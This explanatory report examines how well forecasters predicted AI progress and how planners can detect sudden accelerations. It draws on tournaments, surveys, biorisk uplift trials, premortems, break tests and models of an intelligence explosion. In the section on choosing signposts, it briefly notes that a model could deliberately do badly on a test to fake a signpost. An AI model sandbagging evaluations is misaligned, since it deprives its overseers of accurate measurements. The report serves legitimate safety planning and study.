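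The two views are closer than they first appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave abrupt change about a one-in-three chance. In the 2021 debate he called it very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. A long ban on using AI this way could therefore lead to a jump when it ended. Otherwise, Christiano expects AI to take about a year to double its impact after its output first matches that of humans, which would give planners some time to react. Yudkowsky thinks the last harmless system might come only two hours before the first dangerous one.

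## Did forecasters see recent changes in AI coming?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from theory, and their bet covered a single event. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts about AI, and enough target dates have passed to check some of those forecasts against what happened. Forecasters could go wrong by extending a trend that then changed pace, or by not extending one that continued. They could also predict a test score correctly but misjudge what it would mean outside the test.

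### Olympiad gold and cheap hydrogen

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

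Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
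| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' logarithmic score is 3.77 and the experts' is 2.45, a difference of 1.32 (lower is better). If an event with the same two forecasts doesn't happen, the superforecasters score better by only 0.07, so they would need about 20 such non-events to offset the olympiad result. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that never happened, which may help explain why the two groups had nearly identical overall accuracy. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because one rapid improvement in language models led to most of them.

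Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

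The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to specialists' optimism about their own field, not just to greater knowledge.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extension. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored well in this tournament while missing every advance in AI. An average score over 38 questions doesn't show which errors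 would have mattered most to a planner.

The tournament also doesn't show whose views of the distant future to trust, because accuracy on its 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-run risks to humanity.

### One year ahead

The website AI Digest ran a survey with a much shorter horizon, in which 421 people forecast around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of that year. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

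| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
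| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters saw most of the benchmark progress coming. They were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI analysed the results and read some participants' explanations for their forecasts. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 on RE-Bench, a range that includes the outcome, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Some of the highest RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the theoretical maximum score of about 1.8.

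The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some participants argued that the tasks were very hard and did not extend the existing trend, which then continued. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. Benchmark data could not have corrected that assumption about companies' behaviour.

The median revenue forecast was only about half the outcome, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Participants saw a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure participants were given. The same multiple of the newer figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and outcome.

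Faster revenue growth accounts for the rest. Many participants assumed a stable trend and extended past growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold, and the assumption failed within twelve months. They made a different mistake about public concern. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the public's list of national problems, but concern barely rose even though AI improved about as fast as they had predicted.

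People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not favour either view of the long term.

### Choosing too slow a trend

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of more established experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Since June 2025, they have answered regular surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

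Several of their forecasts already look too low. In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

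That result rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the report. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. With five successes in 15 attempts, GPT-5.2's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was wrong about the record score, but the score is weak evidence that ability jumped by five years' worth of progress.

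The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons show more clearly which trend its members had in mind. For this question they used the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, not the usual 50%. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Counting from the opening day, the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of

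255 days ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 216 days

This is close to METR's old figure of 207 days and much slower than the 131 days it found for models released since 2023. If the 80% horizon had grown at the faster rate, it would have reached about 5.8 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert's forecast is therefore consistent with extrapolating the older trend, which METR's newer data had already given reason to doubt.

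On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The record had doubled in less than three weeks, although METR's estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from comparing two models. The year-end forecasts could still be nearly right, but only if the record hardly rose in the remaining seven months.

The experts expected a sharp slowdown in later years. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but the old 207-day trend, extended from 1.5 hours, reaches that length in September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of more than two years. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is much closer to the old trend. The median expert may be a different person on each question, so these answers may not reflect any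 one person's view. But as a group, the experts appear to have extended a slow trend for a few months and then expected growth to slow further.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI in general and reached a similar verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He also reviewed his own predictions from March 2025. He had correctly expected the main drivers of progress to keep working, but his figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were too low. This was a retrospective review on his own blog, without the fixed questions of a tournament, so it is weaker evidence than the panel's record.

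Extending trends seems to have worked well in at least one case. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters. One contest doesn't prove that AI is better in general, and successful extrapolations are easier to remember than failed ones.

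The panel members have revised their views only slightly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.4. Many of the questions that most divide the panel have not been resolved yet. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

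### From a virology test to a laboratory

Planners who correctly forecast a benchmark score still have to estimate its consequences, and biology has provided the most direct test of whether people can do that. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median chance given to a move from "medium" to "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, but that rating rose too.

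A 30% forecast of something that then happens is not a bad miss by itself, but Epoch AI saw a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Many participants had looked for models that could invent new threats, and had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. However, the question depended on OpenAI's own rating of its models, which is a judgment about risk and doesn't measure how many people the models helped.

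In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

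A forecaster who held both views would have to give the capability at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3% overall risk. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But the researchers then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that AI had already reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, tested in April 2025, months after the survey.

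By the experts' own figures, their estimate of the risk should then have risen fivefold. No one seems to have surveyed the same people again, but the institute asked a different group a similar question later in 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

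This second group may not have known about o3's result, or may have given it less weight than the first group had expected to. They may also have been counting on safeguards. In the earlier study, the experts thought that protecting AI models against misuse and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Also, people asked to imagine that AI matches top virologists years ahead of schedule may imagine faster progress in everything else too, and so give a higher risk than the test result alone would justify.

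Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to collect forecasts of the results of an experiment, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The experiment tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models, without the models' usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

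The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. In the AI group, four of 77 succeeded, compared with five of 76 in the internet group.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
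| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the tasks, but only four did. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, though there were only 17 of them. They may have underestimated how much of their own skill comes from years of practice, which beginners can't get from reading instructions.

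It is less certain whether the forecasters were also wrong about how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. The trial had only nine successes in total, so Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes all three forecasts in the table. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on the core sequence by a factor of about 1.3, although the interval again included no effect. The virologists' medians implied the same ratio, even though their forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate.

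The AI group did get further through the work, with a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly, one of the three core tasks. Models often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials for that task, and as with the 50-step tasks described earlier, one failed step was enough to ruin the result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

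AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to hands-on work. The benefit was also uneven, and on one set of long virology questions the group with AI did no better than the group without it.

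In the same year, one group of forecasters predicted that a test result would come years later than it did, and another overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. The first error lowers an estimate of the risk and the second raises it, so a forecaster who made both could reach a sensible estimate by luck, and correcting only one could make the estimate worse. For example, someone who learned about o3's virology score but not about the trial would have had good reason to raise their estimate a great deal.

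After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small partly because they saw only a weak connection between the trial's results and the risk of an outbreak. If a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold improvement, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would only about double, to 0.7%.

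They did not expect such a result soon. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that means about five successes in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030, compared with four in 2025. Having overestimated AI's usefulness once, they now expected it to improve slowly, much as the expert panel had expected slow progress on benchmarks. One necessary step, choosing the right DNA sequences, held many of the beginners back, so a model that learned to do it could raise the success rate much faster than they forecast.

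## How can discontinuous risks be found early?

Before the data show any change, planners can list ways a trend might break, though most of them will never happen. As new data arrive, planners can run statistical tests for signs that the trend has broken. These tests give firmer evidence, but only after the new trend has continued for some time.

A hypothetical plan shows how the two fit together. In February 2026, a company decides that safeguards against misuse of its AI agents can wait until January 2028, because it assumes agents improve at a known rate. The longest measured time horizon is 12 hours, and the company thinks agents will become dangerous at 192 hours (nearly five weeks of full-time work), which is four doublings away. At METR's old doubling time of about seven months, agents would reach that threshold in June 2028, five months after the safeguards are ready. If the doubling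 time is actually four months, they would reach it in June 2027, leaving the company unprotected for seven months.

### Listing a plan's assumptions

In the late 1980s the US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, mainly by projecting current trends. RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed an alternative that starts from what a plan takes for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

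1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Identify the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show an assumption to be weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make a helpful assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

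Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests heavily on it. The dangerous assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and planners can ignore the rest. Some dangerous assumptions have been part of an organisation's routine for so long that nobody remembers making them. People tend to underrate whatever a list leaves out, as the fault-tree experiments found. Dewar suggests presenting the list as all the assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages readers to add others.

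In the second step, planners consider what could happen, not only what they expect to happen. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Several developments could have changed that, and the one that did, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have seemed the most plausible. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise against shortening the list of assumptions early. If it becomes unmanageable, they suggest keeping the assumptions that carry the most risk, roughly their importance multiplied by their probability of failing. But planners estimate that probability themselves, so if they are too sure of a trend, they could drop the assumption that it will continue from the list.

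To rely less on current trends, the RAND team ran an exercise with 16 analysts and army officers. Each imagined waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, such as a United Nations strong enough to enforce sanctions. But all of them worked at RAND, so they may have shared some blind spots.

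For the AI company, part of the result might look like this:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every seven months | Progress speeds up | Two models in a row stand at least 1.2 doublings above the planned line | Start the slowest parts of the work now |
| Agents are harmless below 192 hours | A shorter task turns out to be enough | A model completes a dangerous task in a controlled test | Prepare a simple restriction on access |
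| Public results cover the best models | Developers keep stronger models private | A developer reports a much better internal model | Arrange to see private results |
| Safeguards take six months to install | The work proves harder than expected | A trial installation misses its deadline | Run the trial on a current model |

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and genuine. In one Army workshop, participants could not find any single event that would show the Army turning away from its global role, because any one event, such as a United Nations peacekeeping mission, might be an exception. "Agents are improving faster" is just as ambiguous, but anyone can check whether two models are 1.2 doublings above a trend line. A signpost is not genuine if somebody can fake it, for example if a developer can withhold its best results or a model can deliberately do badly on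 a test.

A signpost is also more useful if it appears before the assumption fails. When the oil company Shell considered building a huge platform for the Troll gas field, the case for building it assumed that gas prices would not fall. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to open no more than 35% of the market to Soviet oil and gas. Shell therefore watched for better relations between the Soviet Union and NATO, which could end the agreement and let in cheap gas. The AI company could likewise watch for causes of faster progress, such as a rise in the share of research that AI systems do, in addition to watching the horizon itself.

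There is little evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises. Dewar admits that it is hard to count surprises that didn't happen, and offers two cases instead. In 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. In 1987 the team found that proposed Army doctrine assumed a lasting American lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine in response, but the lead lasted anyway. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. That standard is weak because planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't improve their plans.

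### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem starts by supposing that a plan has failed, instead of starting from the plan's assumptions. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, and his article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each team member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

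The AI company's leader might ask staff to imagine that it is January 2028 and that an agent did serious damage last summer, before the safeguards were ready. Someone might then mention that the safeguards team always loses its staff to product launches. These staff losses could ruin the plan even if the seven-month trend holds, and no chart of AI progress would show them.

In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but they did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites the experiment for his claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons correctly by 30%. The review *The premortem* points out that the experiment did not show this.

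Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu outbreak, and the premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found that confidence fell among 53 students judging a response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. If a plan has a 70% chance of success, a 15-point drop improves a forecast of 90% but worsens a forecast of 70%.

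In the most relevant test, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop and Bischoff compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. They gave teams of four to six experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case, so a panel of experts could check whether the teams had found the risks that the original planners missed. The premortem teams found more of these, and more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible. In Gallop's thesis, the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. But the 101 participants made up only 17 to 25 teams, and a study of a single torpedo plan can't show how well the method works on an AI plan.

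*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Participants who imagined failing became less confident, but they were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results. An AI team might similarly blame a rival's stronger model and overlook that nobody on the team was checking the results. A leader could counter this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the team controls.

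Practitioners report better results. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed almost eight years of premortems and found that a team could identify up to 60 risks, and responses to them, in about half a day. But this count does not measure how many of the risks later caused trouble.

### Working backwards from an unlikely event

Intelligence analysts use a related method, called high-impact, low-probability analysis, for events that seem unlikely but would matter a great deal. In the version described in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government manual, the analyst defines the event precisely and works out one or more plausible paths to it, including possible triggers. For each path, the analyst lists early indicators and anything that could divert events from it.

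For the AI company, the event could be a horizon of 192 hours by January 2027, a year before the safeguards are due. This would take four doublings in 11 months, or one every 2.75 months. AI systems might speed up research enough to cause it, and one early sign would be shorter gaps between major improvements. Or a developer might release a much stronger model that it had kept private. There would be no public warning, but the developer's staff might suddenly start using far more computing power. A pause in training or a shortage of chips could block either path.

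This analysis yields signposts for an event that the planners would otherwise dismiss, but it can also make the event seem too likely, as the story of an invasion of Poland did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The company should therefore write down the event's probability before working out the paths to it, and raise that estimate later only for a reason it can state.

The evidence for such techniques is also thin. In 2016, RAND researchers reported that American intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate whether their structured techniques worked.

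### Testing for a break at a known or unknown date

Once new results arrive, an analyst can test whether the trend has changed. The simplest case is a break at a date chosen beforehand. Suppose an analyst has 22 quarterly gains in some measure of AI ability, and wants to know whether the average gain changed when a new training method came in. The analyst calculates how far the gains lie from a single average, and then how far they lie from separate averages before and after the date:

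*F* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ (*S*₂ ÷ 20)

*S*₁ is the sum of squared errors with one average and *S*₂ is the sum with two. The 20 is the number of observations minus the number of averages, which is two. If *S*₁ is 8 and *S*₂ is 6, *F* is 6.7. *F* would exceed 4.35 by chance only 5% of the time, so this looks like a real break.

The same result is much weaker evidence of a break if the analyst searched for the date. When there is no break, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The standard remedy, which Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 and Donald Andrews developed in 1993, is to calculate the statistic for every allowed date and compare the largest value with a stricter threshold (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time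 Series*). For a search over the middle 70% of a long record, that threshold is about 8.7, so a result of 6.7 falls short. An analyst who picks a date after looking at a chart has also searched for it.

A search of this kind usually excludes dates near either end of the record, because a few observations aren't enough to estimate a new average. With 22 quarters, leaving out 15% at each end prevents the test from finding a break in roughly the last nine months, which are the months that matter most to a company deciding whether its plan still holds.

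Casini and Perron also warn that the tests can give too many false alarms when errors are strongly correlated over time. A few good quarters in a row then look like a lasting change, and Farmer and Lafond found such runs in technology costs. A test for one break can miss a burst of progress that ends, because the trend is the same before and after it. Casini and Perron therefore recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit, such as five.

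### How long a faster trend stays hidden

A company with a fixed plan can compare each new model with the line it planned on. Suppose growth switches from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one. After *t* months, the gap between a typical new model and the old line is

*t*/4 − *t*/7 doublings

or about 0.107 doublings a month. Individual models also vary around the trend. A measurement uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, read as a 95% range, has a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, and real differences between models add to that. If the total scatter is 0.6 doublings, a typical new model stands two standard deviations above the old line when the gap reaches 1.2 doublings. This takes about 11 months. By then capability has grown sevenfold, when the old trend would have tripled it.

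| Scatter, in doublings | Months until a typical model stands out | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 2.6 times |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 7 times |
| 1.0 | 18.7 | 25 times |

In the invented plan, agents on the faster trend reach 192 hours after 16 months. An alarm after 11 months leaves only five months to install safeguards that take six.

Waiting for one surprising model also causes false alarms. If the old trend still holds and errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of models will land more than two standard deviations above the trend line by chance. With ten new models a year, the annual chance of at least one false alarm is 21%. The signpost in the company's table requires two such models in a row, which makes false alarms much rarer but delays real ones.

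A running sum of errors, known as a CUSUM, makes better use of the data because it counts small surprises too. After each model, the analyst calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − 0.5)

where the error is the model's distance above the old line in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps chance errors from building up, and an alarm sounds when the sum reaches 4. Suppose one model comes out each month. If each lies exactly where the faster trend predicts, the sum reaches 4 in the ninth month, when capability has grown nearly fivefold. With no break, false alarms come about once in 340 models, compared with once in 44 for the single-model rule.

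An alarm in the ninth month leaves the company seven months, just enough to install its safeguards. But the calculation assumes that the company knows the old trend and the scatter exactly, and that errors are independent. With a scatter of one doubling, the alarm comes in the thirteenth month, which is too late. Casini and Perron add that CUSUM-type tests can be less likely to detect larger breaks, because a large break can also inflate the estimated scatter. The company can reduce this problem by estimating the scatter from older data.

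### Two reported accelerations

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the trend of its capability index. The best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI chose April 2024 because it fitted the data best, so the break must meet the stricter statistical threshold that applies when the date is found by searching. The data ran to December 2025, 20 months after the apparent break.

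Later results provide a check that doesn't depend on the search. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the best score would have reached about 158 by early September 2026 at the old rate, or about 166 at the faster rate. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is close to the faster trend and nine points above the slower one, though this is only one model.

The date of the break is less certain than the change of pace. Epoch AI's later figure of 14 points a year starts from September 2024 rather than April. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, so if progress sped up in April, reasoning models can't be the whole cause.

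In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing just under threefold a year. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to less than five months, or more than fivefold growth a year, and the newest models were above even that trend.

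The doubling time could be shorter in the later estimate even if the pace didn't change. The Institute may have fitted a different period, and an estimate based on a few recent models can change a lot when one more is added. The Institute also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon, which makes an error in the Institute's own cyber tasks a less likely explanation. But the measures cover many of the same models. If developers trained those models especially hard on tasks that resemble tests, progress on all the measures could speed up together without a matching change in real work.

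For the invented plan, it hardly matters whether the break came in April or September 2024. Both dates are well before February 2026, so the company built its plan on a growth rate that had probably already changed.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test that is too easy can also hide a break. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and reported a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones, and METR can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

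The company's test would not work with this limit. Agents that start at 12 hours and follow the four-month trend pass 16 hours in less than two months, when they are only about 0.2 doublings ahead of the old trend. The gap takes 11 months to reach 1.2 doublings, and by then METR would have to measure a horizon of about 84 hours, five times its limit.

A ceiling can also make faster progress look like a slowdown. If an analyst enters "at least 16 hours" as 16 for several models in a row, growth will appear to have stopped. Treating each figure as a minimum avoids this error but can't show how fast the horizon is growing. Percentage scores near 100% can mislead in the same way. A model that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its failures, but its score has risen by only two points.

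Planners can gain some time by tracking a stricter measure, the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's was about 3.1 hours. If the 16-hour limit applies there too, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach it in about nine and a half months. That is still less than 11 months, so the company also needs harder tasks. Timing 20 tasks of 192 hours each, with three experts per task, would take 11,520 hours, or nearly six years of one person's work. Test developers therefore have to start long before models reach the 16-hour limit.

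### Detecting an intelligence explosion

The examples so far assume that the growth rate changes once and then stays constant. If AI speeds up its own development, the rate keeps rising, so the signal gets stronger while the time left to act gets shorter. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how much warning an ideal observer would have.

In Li and colleagues' model, progress comes in separate improvements. Each one multiplies capability by the same factor, and the random waits between them get shorter on average. The model starts from a doubling time of about 4.5 months and assumes that each doubling of capability speeds up the arrival of improvements by about 31%. With enough of this feedback, the waits shrink so quickly that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Li and colleagues treat this "explosion" as a feature of the model and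 say their figures are not forecasts.

The observer watches a set number of improvements and then decides once whether they are arriving at a steady or a rising rate. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time in either case, the observer needs approximately

3.2 ÷ *ℓ*^(2/3) improvements

where *ℓ* is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. The evidence accumulates roughly as *ℓ*² times the cube of the number of improvements, because each one adds to the gap between the steady rate and the rising one. Halving *ℓ* therefore requires only about 1.6 times as many. The formula is accurate for small improvements, and the table gives the exact results.

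| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months before the decision | Average months left | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 17 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 512 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 100,000 times |

An observer can detect the acceleration while most of the time remains if progress consists of many small improvements, but only almost at the end if it comes in a few large ones. Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, so nobody can tell which case applies.

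Real observers would do worse than the ideal one, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting rate, when the acceleration would have begun and how strong it would be. Outsiders see published papers and released models, often months later. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 59% more improvements to detect an acceleration. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth.

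Detecting an acceleration also doesn't show that it will continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Delays could similarly limit AI progress. In a related model, Li and colleagues show that if improvements always take a fixed time to put into use, capability never becomes infinite. With a three-month delay, though, growth still accelerates, and the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months.

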